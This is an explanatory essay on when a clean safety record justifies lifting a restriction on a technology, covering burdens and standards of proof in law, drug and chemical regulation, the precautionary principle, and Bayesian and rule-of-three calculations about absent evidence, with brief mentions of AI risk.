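# Burden of proof and the absence of observed harm: when to lift a restriction on a technology

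## Two ways to set and lift a restriction

A restriction on a technology is a rule that bans it, requires a licence for it, or limits who may use it and how. Governments often impose one before anyone has come to harm, because they fear an outcome whose likelihood nobody can yet estimate. After people have used the technology within the limits for some years without the feared harm appearing, a manufacturer, a group of researchers or a minister asks for the restriction to be lifted. Biologists asked for this in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, partly because no harm had appeared. Whether the absence of observed harm justifies lifting a restriction is now also a question for AI models.

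How much a few years without observed harm should sway the decision-maker depends partly on the evidence and partly on a rule, often unstated, about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Burden, standard and default

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Lawyers divide it into two burdens, which Justice O'Connor distinguished in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the obligation to present evidence at a given point in a proceeding. The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the two sides' evidence is about equal. The burden of persuasion matters more for decisions about restrictions, because evidence about feared harms is often inconclusive.

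In that case, the ruling changed when the burden of proof moved. Brian Schaffer's parents thought a Maryland school district's plan for their disabled son was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for his private schooling. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden back on the parents, following the ordinary rule that whoever wants to change the present state of affairs bears the risk of failing to prove the case. Justice O'Connor added that very few cases end in a tie. That may be true of school disputes, but it is less reassuring when the feared event is one that nobody has seen.

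The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. The U.S. Supreme Court described three standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the claim is more likely true than not, and the parties share the risk of a wrong decision roughly equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so society bears almost all of that risk. The "clear and convincing" standard falls between these two, and the Court required it before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely.

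Their reason for stopping short of the criminal standard is also relevant to technology. Because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain, a state might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was both ill and dangerous, and patients who needed treatment would go without it. If the available science cannot meet a standard of proof, the decision will always be the same, whatever the evidence.

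A default is the outcome that follows if nobody proves anything. In a criminal trial the default is acquittal, so a defendant who calls no witnesses can still be acquitted. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *In re Winship* (1970) that the reasonable-doubt standard gives "concrete substance" to the presumption of innocence.

New medicines have the opposite default. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, a federal appeals court said the burden is on the company sponsoring the drug to demonstrate that it is safe and effective. Proof of effectiveness requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The Code of Federal Regulations also lists insufficient information about safety as a separate ground for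 refusal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, can therefore keep a drug off the market without showing that it is harmful.

### Imposing a limit and lifting one

Arguments about the burden of proof often treat two questions as one: who must prove what before a restriction takes effect, and who must prove what before it is lifted. A regime can answer them differently, and its answers can change over the life of a single product.

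A drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it, but after approval it stays on sale unless the agency acts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the agency can withdraw approval on safety grounds if it finds that experience or tests show the drug to be unsafe. It can also do so if new evidence, taken together with the old, reveals that the drug "is not shown to be safe". For the second finding, the agency does not have to prove harm; it only has to show that the manufacturer's original proof of safety no longer holds.

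European pesticide law works similarly. A company that seeks approval for a substance must show that it meets the criteria. If the European Commission wants to restrict an approved substance before the approval runs out, the Commission must show that the substance no longer meets them. Solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts is enough, even if the science remains unsettled. The Commission restricted three insecticides in 2013 because of the risk to bees, and the makers Bayer and Syngenta sued. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced that the Commission had shown that the three substances no longer met the criteria, which had become considerably stricter on bees. The restrictions later survived an appeal, and the campaign group PAN Europe welcomed the result in *European Court of Justice confirms 2013 restrictions on neonics* (2021).

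Vehicle safety follows a third pattern, in which whoever wants to change a rule must explain why, whether the change adds or removes a restriction. In 1981 the US road-safety agency withdrew a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that withdrawing a safety standard gets the same judicial scrutiny as issuing one. It rejected car manufacturers' argument that judges should review the withdrawal as leniently as a decision not to make the rule in the first place. An agency that changes course must give a reasoned analysis beyond what it might need to give if it had never acted.

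The table sets these beside a more familiar restriction, the ban on late-night driving that some places impose on new drivers.

| Restriction | Before the limit applies | Before the limit goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US ban on selling a new drug | Nobody proves anything about the drug; the ban is the default | The company shows that the drug is safe and effective |
| EU restriction on an already approved pesticide | The Commission shows that the substance no longer meets the criteria | The company shows that it does |
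| US vehicle safety standard | The agency gives reasons for the rule | The agency gives reasons for dropping it |
| Night-driving ban for new drivers | Nobody proves anything about the driver | The driver completes a set period without an offence |

A person can consistently hold that regulators should need little evidence to impose a limit and that its opponents should need a lot to remove it. One can also consistently hold that a limit adopted on little evidence should be easy to remove. Neither view follows from the decision to impose the limit, so each needs its own argument.

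### The precautionary regime and the record-based regime

A precautionary regime keeps a limit in place until those who want the activity show that it is safe enough. The name comes from the precautionary principle of environmental law. Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, described the principle's core as restricting activities with uncertain but potentially serious consequences "until the uncertainty is largely resolved".

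Few official versions of the precautionary principle require a technology to stay restricted until someone proves it safe. Bourguignon's 2015 briefing for the European Parliament, *The precautionary principle*, distinguishes three readings. On the minimal reading, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 exemplifies, uncertainty does not justify inaction. On the median reading, uncertainty justifies action. On the maximal reading, regulators must restrict an activity until someone proves the absence of hazard. Applegate found no official text that expressly required a restriction until proponents prove safety, but noted that licensing schemes for pesticides and medicines work this way, so the requirement is common in practice.

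Applegate also noted that a restriction adopted under uncertainty is tentative, so someone should go on to reduce the uncertainty. But versions of the precautionary principle differ on whether anyone must return to the question, who must then produce the new information, and how persuasive it must be. A restriction can therefore take effect with nothing settled about how it ends. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines partly filled this gap. Under them, Bourguignon reports, precautionary measures should be open to review as new data arrive and able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

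The best short argument for the precautionary regime is that the two possible mistakes are unequal. Keeping a limit on a safe technology deprives people of its benefits for a time, while lifting a limit on a dangerous one may cause permanent damage, possibly to people who gained nothing from it. Applegate cites the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld's fairness argument that regulators will make errors under scientific uncertainty, somebody has to bear the consequences, and precaution places them on those who benefit directly from the hazardous activity. Bourguignon's examples of lessons learned late include leaded petrol. Companies put lead in petrol from the 1920s to the 1990s despite early warnings, and researchers have since linked children's exposure to brain damage and cognitive disorders.

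A record-based regime relaxes a limit after enough exposure with a clean record. Exposure is the number of opportunities the harm has had to occur, counted in units such as flights, patients, miles or hours of operation. A clean record is a stretch of use in which nobody has observed the feared harm, so a record can be clean even if harm occurred unnoticed. The night-driving ban is a small example of a record-based regime, and so is an insurer's discount for years without a claim.

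The case for the record-based regime starts from the fact that nobody can prove the absence of all risk. European judges accept this and do not make the relaxation of a protective measure depend on such proof. If they did, every limit would be permanent. Limits can also do harm. Bourguignon reports the critics' charge that strict precaution would deprive society of useful products, such as antibiotics and vaccines, and of a source of knowledge. The loss of knowledge seems to me the strongest part of the case, because some facts about a technology emerge only in use, and a regime that forbids use until those facts are known may forbid it indefinitely. The record-based regime allows limited use and adjusts the rule to the results. However, somebody bears the risk while the record builds up, and the record describes use under the limit, which may be much safer than use without it.

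Both ways of thinking appeared in a long European dispute over scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats. Scrapie is in the same family as BSE, or mad cow disease, which can pass to humans. EU rules had required farmers to cull whole herds when scrapie was found. In March 2007 a panel of the European Food Safety Authority found no evidence of a link between scrapie and human disease, but said that transmission of such agents to humans could not yet be ruled out. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 September 2009* (2009) quotes the panel's opinion.

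Readers who judge by the record will focus on "no evidence", while more precautionary readers will focus on "could not be ruled out". The Commission relaxed the rules that July to let farmers sell meat from animals that tested clean, but a European court suspended the change. According to Medindia's *EU Court Warns Risk of Infected Meat on Market*, the judges thought that animals that passed the test might still be infected.

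The Commission adopted looser measures again in 2008, and this time the courts upheld them. The General Court ruled that they did not breach the precautionary principle (Agence Europe, *Commission regulation on combating TSE is valid*, 2011), and France lost its appeal two years later. The Commission had relied on new data, which showed no epidemiological link between scrapie and the BSE that could affect humans, and included a new test indicating that BSE was very unlikely among sheep and goats (Agence Europe, *Encephalopathy decision goes against France*, 2013). The lack of a link is a kind of clean record, since nobody had traced human illness to scrapie. The test checked directly whether the dangerous agent was in the animals, which a clean record cannot do.

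### Why a clean record persuades, and what it can miss

People have good reason to find a clean record persuasive, because every use is a chance for the harm to happen. If a technology injured someone in one use out of ten, a hundred uses without an injury would be very unlikely, and anyone who had watched them could reasonably stop worrying that the injury rate was that high.

There are also worse reasons. People see the burdens of a restriction every day, in delayed products and paperwork, while the harm it guards against stays hypothetical. Each year without observed harm makes those who warned of it look a little more foolish, whether or not they were wrong. Counting years is also easier than following an argument about mechanisms, which takes expertise.

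Three kinds of failure can leave a record clean while the danger remains:

- **Rare failures.** A family that goes twenty years without a house fire has not learned that it can throw out the smoke alarm. Most families would have had the same twenty years.
- **Delayed failures.** Sunburn fades within a week or so, but skin cancer may follow decades later. After five summers of sunbathing a person has a clean record and very little information about the cancer. The time between an exposure and the harm it causes is called latency.
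- **Capability-dependent failures.** These can occur only once a technology passes some level of power. A puppy of a large breed jumps up at visitors and hurts nobody. The same habit in a fifty-kilo dog can put a grandparent in hospital, and the puppy's good record, however long, came from an animal too small to do the damage.

Rare failures tend to appear with more use, and delayed failures tend to appear with more time. Neither more use nor more time will reveal a failure that depends on greater capability until the technology has become more capable, and by then the restriction may already have been lifted.

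### The reviewer's questions

Anyone deciding whether to lift a restriction, or judging someone else's decision to lift one, can work through the questions below in order. The burden of proof comes before the arithmetic because a reviewer who sets the burden after seeing the record can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

1. Who must prove what before the limit goes, and to what standard?
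2. How much exposure lies behind the clean record, and what rate of harm could still be compatible with it?
3. If the harm had occurred, would anyone have noticed it and traced it to the technology?
4. Has enough time passed for a slow harm to appear?
5. Was the version that earned the record powerful enough to cause the feared harm?
6. If the answers favour loosening, which part of the limit should go first, and what would bring it back?

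## Deciding who must prove what, and how strongly

The reviewer's first question is who must prove what before a restriction is lifted, and lawmakers and judges have answered it very differently. When the evidence is inconclusive, a restriction can end under one rule and stay in place under another, so anyone who inherits a restriction should find out early which rule applies.

### What the legal texts require

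The most widely accepted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. As Applegate notes, Principle 15 does not mention the burden of proof. It also gives no guidance on when a measure should end.

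In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and took a much stronger position. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. It also drops Rio's requirement that the threatened damage be serious or irreversible, so any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to justify precaution. It sets no standard of proof, though the organisers wrote that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness. Taken literally, it would keep a restriction in place after every inconclusive review. The statement has no legal force, but critics of the precautionary principle often have something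 like it in mind.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is more moderate. Companies carry the burden of proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale. For other products, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger, and the Commission would reverse that burden only case by case. A precautionary measure stays while the data are "inadequate, imprecise or inconclusive" and society considers the risk too high. It can therefore lose its basis if the data improve or if the authorities decide that the risk is acceptable, which the Commission treats as a political judgement. The Commission ties a measure's duration to scientific knowledge rather than to time, so years without observed harm help the case for lifting it only if people have learned something from them.

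American drug law shows why it matters what happens when a regulator does nothing. Under the 1938 law, a drug application was approved automatically if the FDA did not reject it within 180 days, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, though the agency could extend the period by asking for more information. According to the FDA, thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, gave Congress the opportunity to make major changes. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* ended automatic approval, so a drug now stays off the market while its review is unfinished.

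The same act included a small record-based rule for antibiotics, which the government then certified batch by batch. In deciding whether to exempt a drug from certification, officials had to consider, among other things, whether a manufacturer had produced fifty consecutive compliant batches within eighteen months. Such a record was good evidence because the government had checked each batch rather than merely waiting for complaints.

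REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006, also places much of the burden on companies, but its best-known rule is weaker than the slogan "no data, no market" suggests. Article 5 bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU without any registration the regulation requires, which is generally needed once a company makes or imports a tonne a year. To register, the company files data on the substance's properties and uses, but it does not need a finding that the substance is safe. In the terms of *Schaffer v. Weast*, registration imposes a burden of production. Companies bear a burden of persuasion for the most worrying chemicals, which they may use only with an authorisation. The applicant must show either that it controls the risks adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict another chemical, the authorities must show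 that it poses an unacceptable risk.

The U.S. Supreme Court put the burden on the regulator in its benzene decision, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Researchers had linked high exposures to leukemia, but nobody had established the effects of exposure at 10 parts per million. OSHA relied on its general policy for carcinogens, under which it presumed that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. The Court struck down the new limit. In a passage that only three justices supported, Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk.

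Stevens said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be "significant", but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. An industry witness had estimated that existing benzene levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that comes to at most one death per 2,000 workers, half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. OSHA could perhaps have built a case on that figure, but it rejected the estimate and maintained that it did not need one. The old limit stayed in force until 1987, when OSHA produced a risk assessment and again set the limit at 1 part per million.

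International trade law places a burden on the regulator but allows a temporary exemption. Under the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), the World Trade Organization's (WTO) food-safety agreement, a country may not maintain a protective measure "without sufficient scientific evidence". Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets the country act provisionally on what it knows, but it must seek the missing information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

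*Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement* (Lang, 2008) describes a case that Japan lost over this duty. To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, Japan banned imports of apples, cherries and several other products until the exporting country proposed a treatment that protected Japan as well as the ban did. Even after a treatment had passed for one variety of apple, Japan required new tests for each additional variety. The United States pointed out that the same treatments had worked across varieties and that countries that tested by product had seen no failures. As a fallback, Japan argued that its testing rule was provisional, although the rule was 48 years old. The WTO's judges found that Japan had not met its duties of research and review, and that this was enough for it to lose the exemption.

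Lang thinks losing the measure is the wrong penalty for a country that has neglected its research. If the danger is real and the evidence still thin, the country should have to do the research, and its people should stay protected in the meantime. That seems right for a serious hazard. But the threat of losing the measure gives regulators a reason to find out whether they still need it, and Lang's approach would need closer supervision to achieve the same effect.

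| Rule | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | What lifts the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rio Principle 15 | Unassigned, though uncertainty alone cannot justify delay in acting | Not specified |
| Wingspread Statement | The proponent | Proof of harmlessness |
| European Commission, 2000 | The company where sale needs approval; elsewhere usually whoever alleges danger | Better data, or a decision that the risk is acceptable |
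| US drug law after 1962 | The company | Approval, on proof of safety and effectiveness |
| REACH | The company when it registers or seeks authorisation; the authorities when they propose a restriction | Registration or authorisation |
| Benzene decision | The regulator | Failure to show a significant risk, if someone challenges a new limit |
| WTO Article 5.7 | The exporter, while the restricting country keeps up its research and review | Sufficient evidence that the measure is unnecessary, or neglect of research and review |

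### Why the proponent might carry the burden

The first argument for placing the burden of proof on proponents is that they may hold most of the evidence. Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice made this argument in his dissent in the 1995 Nuclear Tests case. France had announced underground nuclear tests in the Pacific, and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen a case from the 1970s. The Court refused because the old case had concerned tests in the atmosphere. Weeramantry reasoned that a state which fears irreversible damage may be unable to prove it, since the state planning the activity may hold most of the evidence. He thought the law had to address this difficulty to protect the environment, and that the precautionary principle did so. He still required more than a bare accusation, but he thought New Zealand had produced enough evidence to require an answer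 from France.

The same imbalance exists between a company and its regulator. The company knows what is in the product, which tests it ran and what its customers complained about. If it bears no burden of proof, it may also benefit from not looking for harm. Until Congress amended the US Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency generally needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous, or that exposure was substantial, before it could order a company to test it. If the company had run no tests, the agency had little evidence to use. edie's *Europe accused of undemocratic revision of the precautionary principle* reports that the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, argues that reversing the burden gives proponents a reason to do the research.

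The case is stronger when the harm is irreversible. Applegate gives the example of CFCs, refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer and that nobody can remove from the stratosphere. This argument is much weaker for harms that people would notice quickly and could repair, because if lifting a limit turns out to be a mistake, little is lost beyond the time it takes to restore the limit.

### Proving a negative, and the cost of waiting

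The oldest objection is that nobody can prove a negative. Hathcock (2000), in *The Precautionary Principle – An Impossible Burden of Proof for New Products*, complained that regulators were demanding impossible proof for new foods. Hathcock worked for a trade association of supplement makers, but a neutral reader could make the same complaint about OSHA's benzene policy. The agency would drop its presumption of danger if someone proved a safe level, but it believed that nobody could.

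This is an objection to demanding impossible proof, and it doesn't show that someone else should carry the burden. Drug companies carry the burden and often meet it, because the FDA asks for adequate tests of safety in a stated use, not proof that the drug can never hurt anyone. A proponent can often show that a risk is below some level, so the regulator should tell the proponent what that level is.

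A second objection is that delay causes deaths. Critics of the FDA have argued this since 1973, when the economist Sam Peltzman linked the 1962 amendments to a steep fall in the number of new drugs. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an article from the critical website FDAReview.org, adds comparisons with other countries and with off-label prescribing, in which doctors use a drug for a purpose that the FDA has not approved. It concludes that the agency does more harm than good. The article is advocacy, and a comparison of the years before and after 1962 cannot by itself separate the law's effect from other causes. Still, the deaths of patients waiting for a drug matter as much as deaths caused by a bad drug, and they are much harder to count.

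In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally that a principle forbidding any step that might cause serious harm forbids every option, including inaction and the restriction itself. Banning nuclear power may lead to more coal smoke, for example, and banning a pesticide may lead to more malaria. Sunstein thinks strong precaution still seems to give clear advice because people fix on one vivid danger and overlook the others. On this view, the burden of proof cannot settle much, because keeping a restriction may also hurt people.

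The philosopher Daniel Steel offered a reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). His version of the principle requires a precaution to be proportional to the threat, which means it must be consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the standard of harm and evidence used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Suppose the rule is to restrict an activity when there is a scientifically credible account of how it could lead to catastrophe. Unchecked greenhouse gas emissions meet that standard and a moderate carbon tax does not, so the rule can consistently support the tax. A ban on polio vaccine would fail the consistency requirement, because it would predictably cause many cases of paralysis. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that are consistent.

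Steel's version avoids the objection that it would forbid everything, but much of the dispute then becomes about how much harm, and how much evidence, should trigger the rule. Two reviewers who apply it faithfully may still disagree about a particular technology, though each can see which thresholds the other chose.

### Harms that end the game

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, and four co-authors argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that ruin, meaning global and irreversible harm, needs its own rule because it leaves nobody to benefit from later good decisions. For most harms, which are local and limited, they accept the ordinary weighing of harm against benefit.

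Their argument depends on repeated exposure to the risk. If an activity carries a probability p of ruin each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. A risk of 0.1% a year therefore becomes a risk of almost 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Since no yearly benefit can compensate for near-certain ruin, they put the burden of proof on the proponent and set a very high standard. They applied this to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but exempted nuclear power because, they argued, the damage from an accident stays local.

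Critics first objected to applying the rule to modified crops, doubting that these have any realistic path to global ruin. A deeper problem is that almost any policy has some conceivable path to ruin, including a ban on a crop that might have prevented a famine. If a non-zero probability is enough to trigger the rule, it blocks almost every option, which is the paralysis Sunstein described. The arithmetic also assumes that people keep running the same risk for centuries without learning anything or stopping.

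So the rule needs a test for which ruinous scenarios to take seriously. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It starts from general agreement that the probability is above zero, though nobody can state it exactly. A probability above zero would not be enough by itself to pass such a test. The paper's case is stronger where it cites expert opinion, such as a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Sunstein criticises strong precaution, but he also supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators count the costs and the new risks that the precautions create.

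### How low the risk must be

Where the harm is finite, a reviewer can calculate how low the risk has to be. Let B be the yearly benefit of lifting the limit, H the size of the feared harm, and p the extra probability per year that the harm occurs if the limit goes. The expected harm from lifting is p × H a year. Lifting is worthwhile when that is smaller than the benefit:

p × H < B, and therefore p < B / H.

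Suppose lifting the restriction would bring a benefit of $1 billion a year, and the feared harm would cost $1 trillion. The break-even threshold is then a risk of 0.1% a year ($1 billion divided by $1 trillion). At a risk of 0.05%, the expected harm is $500 million a year, so lifting gains society $500 million a year on average. At 0.3%, the expected harm is $3 billion a year, so lifting loses $2 billion a year on average. Ten years without the harm are far too few to show that the risk is below 0.1% a year.

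Each quantity is easy to get wrong. B is the benefit of what the limit currently prevents, which may be a small part of the technology's total value. It should include the lives lost to delay, which is Peltzman's concern. H should include harm to people who gain nothing from the technology. If the harm is irreversible but the limit can be lifted later, the reviewer has a reason to set the threshold somewhat lower, because waiting leaves both choices open. If H is infinite, as Taleb's treatment of ruin implies, the threshold is zero and no evidence can justify lifting the limit. A reviewer who believes that should say so at the outset instead of doing the calculation.

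American workplace law does not use this threshold. In the 1981 cotton dust case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits when setting limits on toxic substances, so B is irrelevant once the agency has shown a significant risk. REACH comes closer, since a company can win an authorisation by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### How sure the reviewer must be

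The standard of proof is how confident the reviewer must be that the risk is below the threshold, and the reviewer can calculate it from the threshold and the size of the possible risk. Suppose a technology is either harmless or carries a 1% chance of disaster each year, and nobody knows which. If the reviewer assigns a probability q to the dangerous case, the overall risk is q × 1% a year. With a threshold of 0.1% a year, q must be below 10%, so the reviewer must be more than 90% sure that the technology is harmless.

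With the benefit held at $1 billion a year, the required confidence rises with the size of the harm:

| Size of the harm | Highest acceptable risk per year | Required confidence that the technology is harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | 0.5% | More than 50% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | More than 90% |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | More than 99% |
| $100 trillion | 0.001% | More than 99.9% |

The first row is the preponderance standard of an ordinary lawsuit. It fits the first row because the two mistakes cost the same. Wrongly keeping the limit forgoes $1 billion a year, and wrongly lifting it gains $1 billion but loses an expected $2 billion, for a net loss of $1 billion. In the last row, wrongly lifting the limit costs 999 times as much as wrongly keeping it, so "more likely than not" would be a reckless standard.

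The most likely estimate of a risk is therefore a poor guide. In the example of the $1 trillion harm, a reviewer might be 90% sure that the risk is only 0.01% a year but see a 10% chance that it is 2%. The average is about 0.21%, twice the threshold, so the limit should stay even though the risk is probably far below the threshold. Evidence that ruled out the 2% risk would change that conclusion.

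Who should carry the burden of persuasion also depends partly on the stakes. If the harm is so large that the reviewer must be 99% sure, the proponent should carry it, and an inconclusive review should leave the limit in place. If the harm is modest and easy to reverse, those who want to keep the limit should have to defend it. In both cases, following Weeramantry's reasoning, the burden of production can fall on whoever holds the information. A company may have to hand over its test results and incident reports even where the regulator must prove that the limit is still needed.

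## Calculating what a record without harm shows

After setting a risk threshold and a standard of proof, a reviewer can calculate how far the clean record goes towards meeting them. This takes little more than school algebra. A few hundred uses without harm can be enough for common harms, but the whole history of an industry may be too short for rare disasters.

### When seeing nothing is evidence

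An argument from missing evidence can be good, though a common reply to a clean record is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Logic textbooks list a related fallacy, the argument from ignorance, which concludes that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares two arguments of this kind: that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, and that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The argument about the drug can be a good one. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) had already concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

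The absence of observed harm is evidence of safety exactly when a dangerous technology was more likely than a safe one to produce harm that someone would observe. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, derives this from the rules of probability and illustrates it with a cabin in the snow. The absence of bear tracks around the cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks, because then the snow would look the same either way. Someone who never looked outside has learned nothing about whether a bear visited. Stephens applies this last point to drugs. If nobody searched for side effects, the lack of reports is no evidence that there are none.

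So the saying is wrong as a general rule. But this argument shows only which way a clean record should move a reviewer's opinion. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of danger are the probability that the technology is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe.

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger beforehand × P(no harm seen, if dangerous) / P(no harm seen, if safe)

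If the fraction at the end equals 1, the record changes nothing. The closer it is to 0, the stronger the evidence of safety.

Suppose a reviewer gives even odds that a new drug is dangerous, and doctors then watch 500 patients closely and see no serious reaction. If a dangerous drug would injure 1 patient in 100, the chance of seeing no reactions is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A safe drug would certainly produce none, so the ratio of the two chances is 0.007, and the probability of danger drops from 50% to about 0.7%. If a dangerous drug would instead injure only 1 patient in 10,000, the same record is much weaker evidence of safety, because even a dangerous drug would have a 95% chance of producing it. The probability of danger then falls only from 50% to 48.8%.

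The same method applies to the earlier example of a technology that is either harmless or carries a 1% chance of disaster each year, where the reviewer had to be more than 90% sure that it was harmless. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, ten years without a disaster lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 50% to 47.5%. The reviewer would need 219 such years to reach the required confidence from the record alone.

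People seem to have some sense of how strong missing evidence is. In a study by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on topics such as privatised transport and cloning, and rated the arguments in them from 0 to 10. Arguments for a positive claim scored only slightly higher than arguments for a negative one (4.5 against 4.3), while arguments from a reliable source scored 5.6 and those from an unreliable source 3.2. In an earlier experiment, Oaksford and Hahn found that fifty studies persuaded people more than one did. It is harder to judge whether fifty studies is a lot, given how rare the harm would be.

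Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the deep past draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any. Brewer defends the practice because it prompts them to investigate related hypotheses. It makes sense for a reviewer, too, to investigate why a record is surprisingly clean. But if there was little expectation of observing harm, its absence is only weak evidence, and a decision to lift a limit usually needs stronger evidence.

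### The rule of three

To update the odds, the reviewer needs a rate of harm for the dangerous case. When nobody can name one, as is often the case, the reviewer can instead calculate an upper bound, which is the highest rate of harm still compatible with the record at a stated level of confidence. James Hanley, a statistician, and Abby Lippman-Hand, an epidemiologist, popularized a shortcut for this calculation in 1983, and Eypasch (1995) explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

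1. Let p be the chance of harm in one trial, such as one operation. The chance of no harm in that trial is 1 − p.
2. If the trials are independent, the chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. Find the p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Take the natural logarithm of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3.
5. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

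By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate after 300 operations without an injury is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one surgeon in twenty would get through 300 operations without injuring someone. The rule is accurate above about 30 trials, and at 20 it gives 15% when the exact answer is 14%. A reviewer who wants 99% confidence can use 4.6 instead of 3.

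Eypasch applied the rule to published reports on keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or to death. Across the reports, the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. One report nevertheless called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch thought statements of this kind premature or even irresponsible when based on a single study.

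Treating an upper bound as an estimate can overstate the risk. When a side effect is discovered only after a drug is on sale, official guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to decide how common to call it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a reaction look more frequent than it is. A trial in which nobody had the reaction still produces a high bound if the trial was small.

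The bound also applies only to the unit that the reviewer counted. Cook gives a proofreading example in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. Two hundred pages without a typo give a bound of 1.5% per page. Two hundred sentences without one give the same bound per sentence, which is a much weaker result for the book as a whole. Cook adds that the expected number of typos rises with the length of the book.

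Lifting a restriction usually increases use, so a risk too small to show up under the restriction could cause many accidents afterwards. Suppose 100 laboratories have worked under a limit for ten years without an accident. That makes 1,000 laboratory-years, so the upper bound on the accident rate is 0.3% per laboratory per year. If 10,000 laboratories take up the work once the limit is lifted, the same bound allows for up to 30 accidents a year.

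For the feared disaster, with a threshold of 0.1% a year, the rule gives 3 / 0.001, or 3,000 clean years. Ten clean years give an upper bound of 26% a year, calculated with the exact formula because the rule is inaccurate for so few trials. Counting each factory or laboratory separately doesn't help if the threshold applies to the technology as a whole. A thousand factories complete 3,000 factory-years in three years, but each may contribute only a thousandth of the total risk. The reviewer would then need 3 million factory-years, which would still take 3,000 years to collect.

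### What the reviewer believed beforehand

The 95% in the rule of three means that if the rate were higher than the bound, a record without harm would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which is what most people want to know. To calculate that probability, a reviewer needs a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed before the record began. Cook shows that if every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, the probability that the rate is below 3/n is also about 95% when n is large.

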